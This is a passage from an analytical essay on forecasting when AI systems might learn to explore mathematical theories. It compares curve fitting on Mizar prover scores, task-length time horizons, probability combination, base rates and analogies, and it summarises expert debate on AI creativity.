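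After the Navier–Stokes proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes his view that people have permanently lost their place as the main provers of theorems. Maynard's complaint about the same proof is compatible with this, because a machine can be better at proving theorems and still produce a result mathematicians can't use. A forecaster should record Aaronson's claim under proof search and Maynard's under explanation.

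### Has any system explored a theory?

The unit distance disproof is the best evidence in favor. The model brought in tools from another field, and the approach proved useful elsewhere. An explorer has to do this too. But the model answered a question that people had been asking for decades, and the sources that praise its method don't credit it with asking a new one.

Aletheia came a little closer to posing a new problem. According to Feng and colleagues, it solved Erdős problem 1051 and then led the work of generalizing it, which became a research paper. Mathematicians often find new questions by extending solved problems. But people took part in the generalization and wrote the paper.

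In its answer to a probability problem in First Proof's second batch, ProofCouncil arrived at an important idea but missed the existing work on it. The problem concerned an inequality that depends on a number p. ProofCouncil reduced it to a condition on colorings and used this to settle a family of cases that the referees believed to be new. But it did not identify the condition as a known conjecture in slightly different notation. If it had, it could have used a published theorem to cover every p below about 10^-46.

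Something similar happened with Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. The powers of two have this property, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best construction before 2026 got the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes:

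$$\text{for every }\varepsilon>0\text{, some such set of }n\text{ numbers has its largest member}\le\varepsilon\,2^n.$$

Astra correctly answered a 95-year-old question with a proof that builds a sequence of matrices with special properties. The concept that made sense of the proof came later from a person, Bloom, who rewrote the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, while trying to understand it, and found this more natural.

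The simpler case against is that people chose the starting problem in each of these trials. The two best-controlled tests, First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős, also give no credit for a good question or a useful definition, so a system that had begun to explore might score no better than one that hadn't. OpenAI's October release might contain signs of exploration, since a model may well invent definitions and conjectures while working on 4,000 problems. But only ten of the release's proofs come with even a summary of what the model tried.

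## Turning a track record into a date

To forecast a date from a list of past results, a forecaster has to choose a rule for extrapolating them, and different rules applied to the same record can give dates decades apart. The simplest rule is to fit a curve to past scores and find the year when it reaches a chosen level.

### Fitting a curve to the Mizar scores

The Mizar series is a natural candidate because it covers twenty years and its score has a clear meaning. The score is the share of the library's theorems that provers can prove when no person picks the premises. In *Advances in Formal Mathematics*, Urban shows a 2014 slide that puts this share at about 14 percent in 2003 and about 40 percent a decade later. He had bet on 80 percent, so this section uses that level.

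A straight line through 14 percent in 2003 and 40 percent in 2013 gives

$$\frac{40-14}{10}=2.6\ \text{points a year},\qquad \frac{80-40}{2.6}\approx 15.4\ \text{years},$$

so it reaches 80 percent in about 2028. The same line passes 100 percent in 2036, which is impossible for a share. Forecasters therefore often prefer a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest at 50 percent, and slowly again near the top. The arithmetic is easiest with the log-odds of the share p:

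$$L(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On a logistic curve, L grows by the same amount every year. It rose from −1.82 at 14 percent to −0.41 at 40 percent, a gain of 1.41 in ten years, or 0.141 a year. At 80 percent L is 1.39, so it has another 1.79 to rise. That takes 12.7 years at the same rate, so the curve reaches 80 percent in about 2026.

Both curves overestimated the 2023 result, and the more sophisticated logistic curve was further off. The line gave 66 percent and the logistic curve 73 percent, while the provers of Jakubův and colleagues reached 58.4 percent. One likely reason is that the 2003 figure came from a single system and the 2013 figure from a combination of fourteen methods. Researchers can't expect to repeat the gain from combining methods every decade.

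Both curves rise more slowly when refitted to the later decade, with the scores rounded to 40 and 60 percent. The line now gains 2 points a year and needs ten more years, which gives 2033. The log-odds rise from −0.41 to 0.41, or 0.081 a year, and must rise another 0.98, which takes 12.1 years and gives 2035. This time the logistic curve gives the later date, because the provers have passed 50 percent, where the curve starts to flatten.

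Other defensible choices move the date further.

| Points used | 80% on a line | 80% on a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (2003) and 40% (2013) | 2028 | 2026 |
| 40% (2013) and 60% (2023) | 2033 | 2035 |
| 40.6% (2013) and 58.4% (2023) | 2035 | 2038 |
| 40.6% (2013) and 58.4% (2021) | 2031 | 2033 |
| Best single method, 27.3% (2013) and 40% (2023) | 2054 | 2054 |

The fourth row is included because the result is older than the paper. Urban gave the figure as 60 percent "as of 2021" in his 2022 slides, and he told Rute that he had already announced it in a report that year. Dating the result two years earlier makes the forecast date about four years earlier. The sampling error of almost two percentage points either way is enough by itself to move the straight line's date between 2038 and 2033.

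The last row gives the forecast date for one method proving 80 percent of the theorems in 30 seconds. This is a different question, but a reasonable one for someone who wants to know how fast provers themselves are improving. The date is about two decades later.

Curve fitting did better on the easier version of the test, with human premises. A straight line from the 2003 share through the 2013 share of 56.2 percent reaches 80 percent in 2028 if the 2003 share was 40 percent, as Jakubův and colleagues say, or in 2023 if it was about a third, as Urban's thesis says. The pooled total passed 80 percent in June 2024, but a total without a time limit can only go up, and some of the success comes from people continuing to try.

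The method works best where people already know how to solve the problem and lack only computing power. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave an example in an interview with Epoch AI recorded before the results of summer 2026. Computational number theorists sometimes predict the year in which a problem will be solved by working out from Moore's law when computers will be fast enough. Litt finds these predictions reasonably accurate. If a known search needs a thousand times more computation than anyone can afford today, and affordable computation doubles every two years, the search becomes feasible in about twenty years, since ten doublings make a factor of about a thousand. Nobody has shown an algorithm for theory exploration that needs only a faster computer.

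### What the curves leave out

Every date in the table refers to the same kind of event, in which provers prove four-fifths of a library that people had written by 2013. The scores for 2003, 2013 and 2023, and all the fitted dates, would be the same whether a laboratory secretly built a complete theory explorer in 2020 or nobody ever builds one. The scores and dates therefore can't help to distinguish these two cases.

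To get from the curve to exploration, a forecaster has to add a delay k:

$$T_{\text{exploration}}=T_{80\%}+k$$

The Mizar scores don't measure k, the delay between a system proving 80 percent of the library and learning to explore. The delay could even be negative if a system learned to explore first. Forecasting exploration for 2035 because the logistic curve reaches 80 percent that year assumes that k is zero.

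Urban's 2022 slides list theory exploration separately from choosing premises and guiding provers. In them, he describes creating interesting conjectures as one of the most interesting things mathematicians do, then asks "how?". He also reports an experiment in which a language model trained on Mizar text produced 33,100 conjectures. The prover ENIGMA proved about 9,000 of them, or 27 percent. One of the false ones was that every differentiable function is increasing. Repeating the experiment every year would yield a new curve, but the percentage could rise because the prover got stronger, the conjectures got better, or more of them were trivial.

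In a message in *Talk on Formal Verification*, Urban (2016) called one of his bets "just a wild guess" based on current results, how fast methods had been improving, and some idea of what people might try soon. A curve fitted to past results doesn't include that last kind of information. Urban added that he could imagine successors to AM that would develop both a theorem and its proof from the axioms alone, but he gave no date for them because "one wild bet seems enough".

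Language models come with a much smoother curve and the same gap. As Williamson explains, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, follows a simple formula:

$$L(N,D)=L_\infty+AN^{-\alpha}+BD^{-\beta}$$

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants estimated from experiments. Companies can use the formula to predict the loss of a model that they haven't built yet. Williamson notes that predicting which questions the model will be able to answer is much subtler. A forecaster would need a second formula that predicts mathematical ability from loss, and a third for the ability to explore.

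### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Some forecasters measure progress in human working time because, unlike a percentage score, it has no upper limit. METR, an organization that tests AI models, compares models with skilled people on the same tasks and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The time horizons of new models have grown roughly exponentially over time.

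Williamson thinks this scale suits mathematics. Research is one of the slowest things people do, and a mathematician can work on a problem for decades without knowing whether the approach is right. He therefore regards the time a person needs as a critical measure of difficulty.

With a horizon H today, a target length H* and a doubling time d, the waiting time is

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H}.$$

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) lists a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or about seven doublings more (log₂(2,000/16) = 6.97). *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, while *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives roughly four months for the recent trend.

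| Length of task | Hours | Doublings from 16 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' work | 1,000 | 6.0 | 24 months | 42 months |
| A year's work | 2,000 | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten years' work | 20,000 | 10.3 | 41 months | 72 months |

Counting from spring 2026, year-long tasks would come within reach between summer 2028 and spring 2030, and ten-year tasks between autumn 2029 and spring 2032. The second range is close to Hilton's forecast of roughly 2029 to 2033 for superhuman mathematical AI, which he also defines using ten years of human work. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, though, because a horizon is based on success on half the tasks, while Hilton's definition requires a system to succeed nearly always, and within hours.

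This method is attractive because errors in the starting point change the answer little. If the true horizon is 8 or 32 hours instead of 16, the date moves by one doubling, which is four to seven months. An error in the doubling time matters much more, because it applies to every doubling. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so all seven doublings lie beyond the range in which anyone has reliably measured the trend. Those tasks mainly involve software, and there is no comparable series for mathematics. Williamson thinks that First Proof gives research mathematicians the best picture of what models can do, but that it hasn't been running long enough to extrapolate from.

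### Is solving time a measure of difficulty?

Litt told Epoch AI that solving time is "not a great way to think about difficulty". The best students have about an hour and a half for each Olympiad problem. A professional mathematician might well take longer, because contests reward a narrow set of techniques that contestants have practised, and because a professional at a desk isn't under the same pressure. The problem's length would then depend on who was timed. Litt thinks the best judgement of difficulty may come afterwards, from the structure of the proof, though he recognises that once a model has found a proof, people are tempted to decide that the problem wasn't hard.

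Research problems are even harder to time. Litt heard of one problem in 2016, failed to solve it, kept it in the back of his mind, and solved it in 2024, using an ingredient that other mathematicians had supplied only in 2023. Eight years of full-time work would be 16,000 hours, but he wasn't working on this problem full time. If he spent 200 hours on it, the two figures would differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, and the forecast date would move by 25 to 44 months. Neither figure accounts for the wait until 2023, which more effort by Litt alone might not have shortened.

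Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, reports that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved at the first attempt a problem on which he had already spent considerable time, according to The Decoder. This is good evidence that the model can do tasks that take an expert a long time. But if the expert hasn't solved the problem, the time spent so far is only a minimum for how long the task would take them.

In the same interview, though, Litt gave the method some support. He said the biggest obstacle to high-quality AI research was that models couldn't do long tasks, such as ones that take a person six months. Once they could do software engineering tasks of that length, he wouldn't be surprised if they started doing good mathematical research too. On the figures above, models would reach that point between spring 2028 and autumn 2029. Burnham, his interviewer, pointed out that this seemed in tension with Litt's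 other complaint, that models lacked good ideas. Litt agreed. He thought that developing a new technique took time, but that it wasn't clear whether time was all it took.

His account of how mathematicians learn suggests another. A person who meets a new mathematical object works out examples and special cases, and gradually develops an intuition for it. Litt said that models couldn't do this with an object missing from their training data. They could look up the paper, but they couldn't become familiar with the object unless a new model was trained. If this is still true, it is a bigger problem for exploration than for solving posed problems, because the concepts an explorer invents can't already be in its training data. A longer time horizon wouldn't necessarily fix it.

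Timing also requires a task with a recognizable end, such as proving that every number with three divisors is the square of a prime. Writing down the definition of a prime takes under a minute, but that time doesn't measure how valuable the definition is.

### Combining the parts

Neither a score nor a time horizon covers all the subproblems, so a forecaster may prefer to estimate each subproblem separately and combine the estimates. Mathematical discovery is automated when the last necessary subproblem is solved. The probabilities in this calculation are invented to show how the method works.

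Suppose that four parts of exploration remain, and that each has an 80 percent chance of being solved within ten years. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are solved is

$$0.8^4\approx 0.41.$$

If the parts are fully correlated, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that all of them succeed is 80 percent. It can't be higher, since the whole can't be more likely to succeed than any one part. It could be as low as 20 percent if no two parts ever failed together, because their 20 percent chances of failure would then add up to 80 percent.

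The answer in practice is probably somewhere between 41 and 80. Imagine that AI progress over the decade will be either fast or slow, with equal chances. In the fast case each part has a 95 percent chance, and in the slow case 65 percent, so the average is still 80. The chance of all four is then

$$\tfrac12\,(0.95^4+0.65^4)\approx 0.50.$$

There are good reasons to expect some correlation, since progress on one part can raise the chances of progress on another. In the 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Urban said three things had held up the machine reading of mathematics textbooks: too few texts in both ordinary and formal language to learn from, no large enough store of background knowledge, and no prover strong enough to fill the gaps in textbook proofs. He expected better reading to produce more formal mathematics, which would train better provers, which would in turn improve reading.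 Similarly, he said in his 2022 slides that a machine that could conjecture the right intermediate statements could cut a hard theorem into pieces small enough for existing provers.

The number of parts is partly a matter of taste, and it affects the result. If someone splits the same work into eight parts and again gives each an 80 percent chance, the combined chance, assuming independence, falls from 41 to 17 percent. Anyone who divides a part in two therefore has to give each half a higher chance, about 89 percent if the halves are independent and their combined chance is to stay at 80 percent.

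The list may also lack something. With a 30 percent chance that an unlisted part is still unsolved after ten years, and assuming that this is independent of the rest, both answers shrink by the same factor:

$$0.41\times0.7\approx 0.29,\qquad 0.80\times0.7=0.56.$$

An error in the other direction is possible as well. A general AI system might learn to explore mathematics without anyone solving the listed parts one by one. If there is an independent 25 percent chance of that, exploration fails to arrive only when both routes fail:

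$$1-(1-0.29)(1-0.25)\approx 0.47.$$

The same step raises 56 percent to 67 percent. The two routes are probably not independent, because the progress that produced a general system would also help with the parts. In the extreme case, a general system would appear only if the parts had been solved anyway, and the 29 percent would not change.

Assumptions that seem reasonable have turned the same 80 percent figure into answers from 29 to 67 percent. Two people who both give concept formation an 80 percent chance can still make very different forecasts because one of them expects a general system to make the list of subproblems irrelevant. The calculation helps identify such disagreements but doesn't settle which answer is right.

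The method can also give a date. Suppose that each part has a constant chance of being solved in any given year, set so that it has an 80 percent chance over ten years. The median wait for one part is then 4.3 years. For all four, if they are independent, the median solves

$$\left(1-e^{-0.161\,t}\right)^4=\tfrac12,$$

which gives t ≈ 11.4 years. A forecaster who expects each part in about four years, and therefore expects the whole in about four years, is out by a factor of more than two. This assumes that work on all the parts goes on at once. If each part could begin only when the previous one was finished, the average wait would be about 25 years.

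### Laplace's rule

A very different approach ignores the details and asks how often things of this kind happen. For something that has never happened, the usual tool is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, at the start, every value of that chance is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

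$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

With no successes in n years, the chance of another failure is (n+1)/(n+2), then (n+2)/(n+3), and so on. Multiplying these for m years, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{within } m \text{ years})=\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

AM dates from 1976, and by 2026 no known system had passed the test of making interesting discoveries for as long as it ran. After those fifty years of failure, the chance of success within the next ten is 10/61, or 16 percent, and it reaches one half after 51 years, in 2077. Another year of failure would lower the 16 percent by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

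The Millennium problems offer a rough test of the rule. Burnham remarked to Litt that one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved fairly soon after the list appeared, so the base rate wasn't zero. One solution in the 25 years from 2001 to 2025 gives a chance of 2/27, or about 7 percent, for another in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. If the proof stands, the result was unlikely under the rule but not astonishing. However, the rule assumes the chance is the same every year, so it gives 2026 the same weight as 2001, even though companies were running thousands of AI agents on such problems by 2026.

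Counting effort would be one way to repair this. If the next ten years bring as much work on exploration as all the years before, the rule gives roughly even odds. If they bring four times as much, it gives about 80 percent. But this requires defining a unit of effort and deciding whether an hour of a machine's work counts the same as an hour of Lenat's.

### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics also has data on how long conjectures take to resolve. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a dataset compiled by the research group AI Impacts. In 2014 the group recorded when the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and, if they had been resolved, when. It updated the list in 2020.

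Averaging the waiting times of the solved conjectures would leave out all the ones still open, which tend to be the slow ones. AI Impacts therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method common in medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. At each age at which a conjecture was resolved, the method takes the number resolved at that age, dᵢ, and the number known to have been open until then, nᵢ, and multiplies the surviving fractions:

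$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

An open conjecture from 1946 therefore counts as unsolved at every age up to its present one. The calculation excludes it at later ages and does not count it as solved.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely. On that curve, the chance that an open conjecture will be resolved in the next ten years is

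$$1-2^{-10/117}\approx 5.8\%,$$

and it is the same whether the conjecture is a year old or two hundred. Bergal warns that the collection has several biases. People may remember an old conjecture better if someone solved it, which would make waiting times look short. They may also remember the hardest ones best, which would make them look long. And there are few data points for the longest waiting times.

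The AI results of 2026 fit the historical pattern if one considers only how old the problems were. The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939, according to Fortune (2026), and the half-life curve leaves about 60 percent of conjectures still open after 87 years. But there were too many results in a short period to fit the pattern. People and AI systems solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős between August and 29 October. At the historical rate, 68 conjectures would yield about 0.1 solutions in three months. The comparison isn't exact, because famous conjectures have had more attention than most Erdős problems, and neglected problems may be solved faster once someone looks at them. But Bloom had tried to leave out the easy ones, and a factor of about 170 is hard to explain by neglect alone. The rate implied by a half-life of 117 years therefore no longer applies when forecasting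 whether an open problem will be solved in 2027, at least for that kind of problem.

### Choosing a reference class

Bergal suggests that the data might help estimate how long theoretical problems in AI will take, to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics. Building a system that explores mathematics could be one such theoretical problem, but it could also be compared with other sets of past cases, and statistics doesn't determine which set is right.

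| Reference class | Chance by 2036 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered conjectures, half-life 117 years | 6% | 2143 |
| Years since the first theorem-proving program, 1954 | 12% | 2099 |
| Years since AM, 1976 | 16% | 2077 |
| Years since 2020 | 59% | 2033 |

In 2020, Urban's group renewed its experiments with language models on Mizar text and, by his account, began to get quite interesting results. A forecaster who thinks these models are a different kind of machine, so that the failures of AM and HR are no evidence about them, would start counting in that year. One who thinks the hard part has always been judging what is interesting, and that language models haven't changed this, would start in 1976. They disagree about what has blocked exploration so far. Settling that requires looking at the systems, and once it is settled, Laplace's rule adds very little.

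Even so, base rates are a useful check on the other methods. Somebody whose list of parts yields a 90 percent chance within ten years should be able to explain why fifty years of attempts count for so little. There may well be a good explanation, given the surge in solutions to Erdős problems in 2026. But people had posed those problems, so the explanation has to be about forming concepts and choosing among them.

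| Method | What it assumes | Answer here | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve fitting | Test conditions stay the same, the curve keeps its shape, and the score is linked to exploration | 80% of Mizar proved automatically between 2026 and 2038, and nothing on exploration | A new score on the 2013 library within 420 seconds; for exploration, evidence that better provers also form better concepts |
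| Task length | Human time measures difficulty, the doubling continues, and software results carry over to mathematics | Year-long software tasks between 2028 and 2030 | A reliable measurement well above 16 hours, or a series of timed mathematical tasks that grows at a different rate |
| Combining parts | The list, the probabilities and the correlations are about right | 29 to 67% within ten years, from invented inputs | A part solved on concepts the system made itself; a system with every listed part that still stalls; a general system that explores without them |
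| Base rates | The future resembles the chosen set of past cases | 6 to 59% by 2036 | A lasting change in the rate of success within the chosen class, or evidence that an obstacle common to the earlier failures has gone |

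## Analogies with other fields, and objections to adding up the parts

Forecasters who don't accept fifty years of failed attempts as a guide often turn to a field where computers caught up with people faster. Such an analogy is a reference class with a single member. Its value depends on whether mathematics shares the conditions that produced the other field's success.

### Chess and Go

Christian Szegedy, whose group at Google had a neural network generate theorems, argues that computers will beat people at finding and proving new theorems by 2030, as they already have at chess and Go, according to *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (Yang-Hui He, 2021). Hilton relies on the same comparison in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He grants that training has other difficulties, such as getting a system to try new things and giving it tasks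 in a useful order, but considers these easier to overcome than a lack of feedback.

In Go, the rules determine who has won, and a computer can apply them with very little computation. A program plays many games against itself, training makes the winner's moves more likely, and the improved program plays itself again. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from human games. Its successor AlphaZero started from the rules alone. Nobody has to judge the moves, so training can continue past human level.

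A proof assistant gives the same kind of feedback, because it can check a proof that no person could have found. Failure also does little harm in both fields. One of Hilton's commenters pointed out that a system that can't prove something can try again or move on, which is rarely possible in the real world.

Self-play has a further advantage that proving lacks. A program playing against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it gets a steady mixture of wins and losses to learn from. A prover working on problems that are too hard may fail at all of them and learn very little, since a failure doesn't show whether a statement is false, unprovable or just difficult. Hilton therefore wants an automatic supply of problems that get harder in small steps. Judging by the proving results of 2025 and 2026, developers have found ways around much of this problem.

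The analogy fails for exploring a theory because the axioms of arithmetic include no criterion for a good theory comparable to Go's rule for winning. Writing a scoring rule can turn exploration into a game, as the FERMAT experiments did with their textbook list, but the system will then pursue whatever the rule rewards. Inventing a game that people still want to play centuries later would be a closer parallel to exploration, and AlphaZero's success at Go isn't evidence that a system could do this.

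Hilton's reasoning suggests that exploration will come later than proving. He expects AI to improve more slowly at work that is hard to check, such as managing a small business. He finds a lag of two to five years or more quite plausible for tasks that require slow and expensive feedback from the real world. He is talking about the economy, but definitions have a similar problem, since their value becomes clear only when people use them. Adding two to five years to his range of roughly 2029 to 2033 would give 2031 to 2038 for exploration. This is a weak estimate because Hilton's lag is the time needed to build a system for collecting feedback, and nobody yet knows what feedback on new concepts such a system should collect.

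### Machine translation

Urban compares formalization with machine translation, which has gradually improved as developers obtained more data. From around 1990, researchers trained translation programs on texts in two languages, such as the English and French records of Canada's parliament. The programs learned which words and phrases tended to correspond, without anyone writing out the grammar.

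Formalization can improve in the same way, and each successful translation adds to the training data.

The two tasks differ in how much error they can tolerate. A person reading a slightly faulty translation of a news article can usually work out what it means, but a few words missing from a formal statement can change the theorem. For example, a number has exactly three divisors if and only if it is the square of a prime. If a translation drops "of a prime", the result is false, since 16 is a square with five divisors, and a search for counterexamples would catch the error at once. But if the translation also keeps only the forward direction, it says that every number with exactly three divisors is a square. This is true and easier to prove than the original, so checking the proof wouldn't reveal the error.

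Machine translation also improved less gradually than the analogy suggests. In 2016 Google began replacing its phrase-based system with neural networks, and quality improved sharply. A curve fitted to the older system's scores would not have predicted this. Translation is therefore good evidence that formalization can keep improving, but weaker evidence about how fast.

It provides hardly any evidence about exploration, because a translator starts with an existing text, while a system deciding which definition to introduce next has no original to work from.

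### Programming

The link between proofs and programs is more than an analogy. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a statement is a description of a kind of data, called a type, and a proof is a piece of data of that type. A proof that A implies B is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean works this way, so the following few symbols are both a proof and a program:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
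  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

It can be read as the theorem that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true, or as a program that swaps the two halves of a pair. One commenter on Hilton's post argued from the correspondence that a superhuman mathematician would, almost by definition, be a superhuman programmer. The commenter limited the claim, with question marks, to functional programming and constructive mathematics, in which proving that something exists means showing how to build it.

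But the correspondence applies only once someone has written the statement. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Writing the full specification takes some thought, even for a task as familiar as sorting. For a product that nobody has made before, deciding what the program should do may be most of the work.

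Hilton thinks AI has improved at coding about as fast as at mathematics, or perhaps a little more slowly. His impression is that the improvement comes from progress on tasks that are easy to check, with some carry-over to the rest. Programming has the same gap as mathematics between carrying out a specification and choosing one, so it isn't an independent precedent for exploration. If AI systems began to choose software projects that people found worthwhile, without being told what was wanted, that would be useful evidence about mathematics too.

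Another commenter thought that if stating a problem formally became equivalent to solving it, new industries might arise, with people running through dozens of designs a day. Deciding what to ask would then be the scarce skill.

### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, became one of its best-known critics. In 1960 he considered the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel could not imagine a program that would choose that meaning. He concluded that success with simpler sentences had not brought researchers closer to fully automatic, high-quality translation.

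The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the first-step fallacy, in which people treat early success as proof that they are on a continuous path to the goal. Dreyfus applied the criticism to AI as a whole. His brother Stuart compared AI researchers' claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

The monkey gets measurably higher with every branch, but its method stops working at the top of the tree. A forecaster with accurate scores can still make the mistake of ignoring the limits of the method that produced them. AM's early discoveries were real, for example, but its rules were of little use once it had moved beyond its starting concepts.

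The later history of translation provides the best reply. Current language models interpret the toy box and playpen example correctly, using knowledge of relative sizes that they learned from text without anyone writing it down for them. Bar-Hillel was largely right that the dictionaries and grammar rules of his time would not lead to good translation, but wrong that no other method would. A forecaster who extrapolated from the programs of the 1950s would have predicted good translation decades too early, while one who relied on Bar-Hillel's argument would have wrongly ruled it out.

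The fallacy also applies only when someone treats a first step as proof. A long series of successes can be good evidence if each one makes the test more like the goal. In 2024, a sceptic could reasonably have said that solving school contest problems brought AI no closer to solving open research problems than climbing a tree brings someone to the moon. By autumn 2026, language models trained partly on checkable answers had gone from contests to the unit distance conjecture and several hard Erdős problems. The objection has therefore lost most of its force against forecasts that AI will solve problems people have posed.

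The objection still applies almost as strongly as before to forecasts of exploration. In every major success in that series, a person supplied the starting question and most of the definitions, and making the questions harder doesn't bring the task closer to exploration. A series that did come closer would first let the system choose its questions within an established theory, then let it choose the definitions, and then test whether it could keep going with concepts of its own.

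### "We just need X"

In the 2025 exchange *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who have both worked on AI alignment theory, examine similar reasoning about general AI. But Benson-Tilsen's objections apply to any forecast based on adding up solved tasks.

Benson-Tilsen reconstructs the reasoning of people who expect general AI soon. They observe that AI systems have learned many new tasks. They grant that these systems may still do much worse on truly novel tasks, but expect current research to fix this soon because the list of tasks AI can do keeps growing. Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies the last step. A longer list supports it only if the newer tasks require more originality than the older ones, and a forecaster has to show that they do.

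He also criticizes people who say "we just need X", where X is a general ability that already exists in some limited form. An idea can be a kind of X without having the power people expect of X. His example is self-play, the method behind AlphaZero. He thinks the self-play of human children contains far more ideas than having a program play against a copy of itself. Listing self-play as solved because of AlphaZero would therefore be a mistake, as would listing conjecture generation as solved because QuickSpec can find equations about lists.

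Benson-Tilsen argues by analogy that if the number of horses pulling a carriage had doubled from one to two to four to eight, it would be wrong to predict that a team of horses would soon pull a skyscraper on a trailer. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but only because people invented other technologies. On this view, a rising curve may well continue, but a forecaster can't assume that the current method will continue it.

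One of his reasons concerns mathematics directly. Nearly all mathematicians publish finished proofs and say little about the failed ideas that led to them, so training data drawn from their papers contains many discoveries but very little of the process of discovering. Demski answers that newer training methods don't depend on copying people. When a computer can check answers, a model can try long chains of reasoning, and developers can train it on the ones that worked. These methods are then limited by what people can test. This is a good answer for proofs but a less convincing one for concepts, since there is no comparable test of whether a definition is worth having.

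In a separate comment, Benson-Tilsen says that coming up with a new concept that mathematicians find interesting is narrower than proving something nontrivial that nobody had proved before. He means that fewer achievements qualify. A system can prove one of the many nontrivial but uninteresting statements that remain unproved, whereas a new concept counts only if people come to value it.

A narrower task isn't always harder, as Benson-Tilsen recognizes. He describes a short program that would print definitions of the form "a topological space in which every subset with property P also has property Q". With 100 properties to choose from, it would print 9,900 definitions. He guesses that some would be new and useful, but he wouldn't be very impressed. Even HR produced a concept, the refactorable numbers, that entered an encyclopedia, so one adopted concept is poor evidence that a system can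 explore. In the 2025 exchange, Benson-Tilsen used a stricter standard. He predicted that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't independently produce many concepts that mathematicians consider as interesting and relevant as human ones.

### Demski's answer

Demski suspects that such arguments are a "god of the gaps," in which critics define creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. He thinks creativity has several dimensions, most of them matters of degree, and that current models are already slightly creative, so he expects them to become more creative.

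Demski also denies that researchers need to foresee every missing part. Another participant in the debate had compared AI progress to whack-a-mole, with a new shortcoming appearing whenever someone fixed an old one. Demski accepts the comparison but points out that researchers can retry as often as they like and learn from each failure what to work on next. This is a fair reply to the objection that a list of subproblems may be incomplete, but it doesn't help estimate how many shortcomings remain.

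His most interesting argument is that proving theorems and forming concepts may not be separate subproblems. He thinks a model that keeps getting better at proving theorems will eventually have to invent new abstractions while it reasons, because understanding harder problems requires them. If he is right, a forecaster who gives concept formation its own date is counting some of the work twice.

Researchers could test this by checking whether a system's proofs of harder problems contain more definitions of its own, and whether it reuses the useful ones in later proofs. The evidence so far is mixed. Astra built a special sequence of matrices to settle Erdős problem 1, but Bloom found the more natural description in terms of lattices. Companies seldom publish a model's full reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how often it invents an abstraction and then discards it.

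By the end of the exchange, Demski had lowered his probability of strongly superhuman AI before 2030 from about 50 percent to about 30 percent after considering what it would require. Either one or two major changes in training would have to be enough, or larger models would have to reach that level before the money for further growth ran out around 2028. Benson-Tilsen still put the chance that the current kind of research would produce general AI by 2030 below 4 percent.

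The results of 2026 have weakened part of Benson-Tilsen's case. He and Demski had agreed that models did badly on novel tasks. Demski said that a model that explained category theory flawlessly would make basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in an unfamiliar way, and that its proofs of new theorems usually assumed what they were meant to prove. These criticisms no longer describe the best systems. But Benson-Tilsen's prediction about concepts still holds. He made it before these results, so Demski's complaint about shifting definitions of creativity doesn't apply to it.

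### The argument from inherent difficulty

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) argue from three premises that finding proofs will remain hard for machines. Their objection is to the part of the forecast that looks safest, since finding proofs is the subproblem with the best track record.

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and its difficulty can be measured by the difficulty of a general problem: given any statement, decide whether it follows from the axioms.
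2. For a wide range of mathematical theories, this general problem has very high computational complexity.
3. If a problem has such high complexity, then computers that people can build and use will find it inherently difficult to decide arbitrary cases of it.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions.

The second premise rests on established theorems. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine for every statement of formal logic whether it is provable. The same holds for provability from any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Faster computers can't change this, because the results cover every algorithm.

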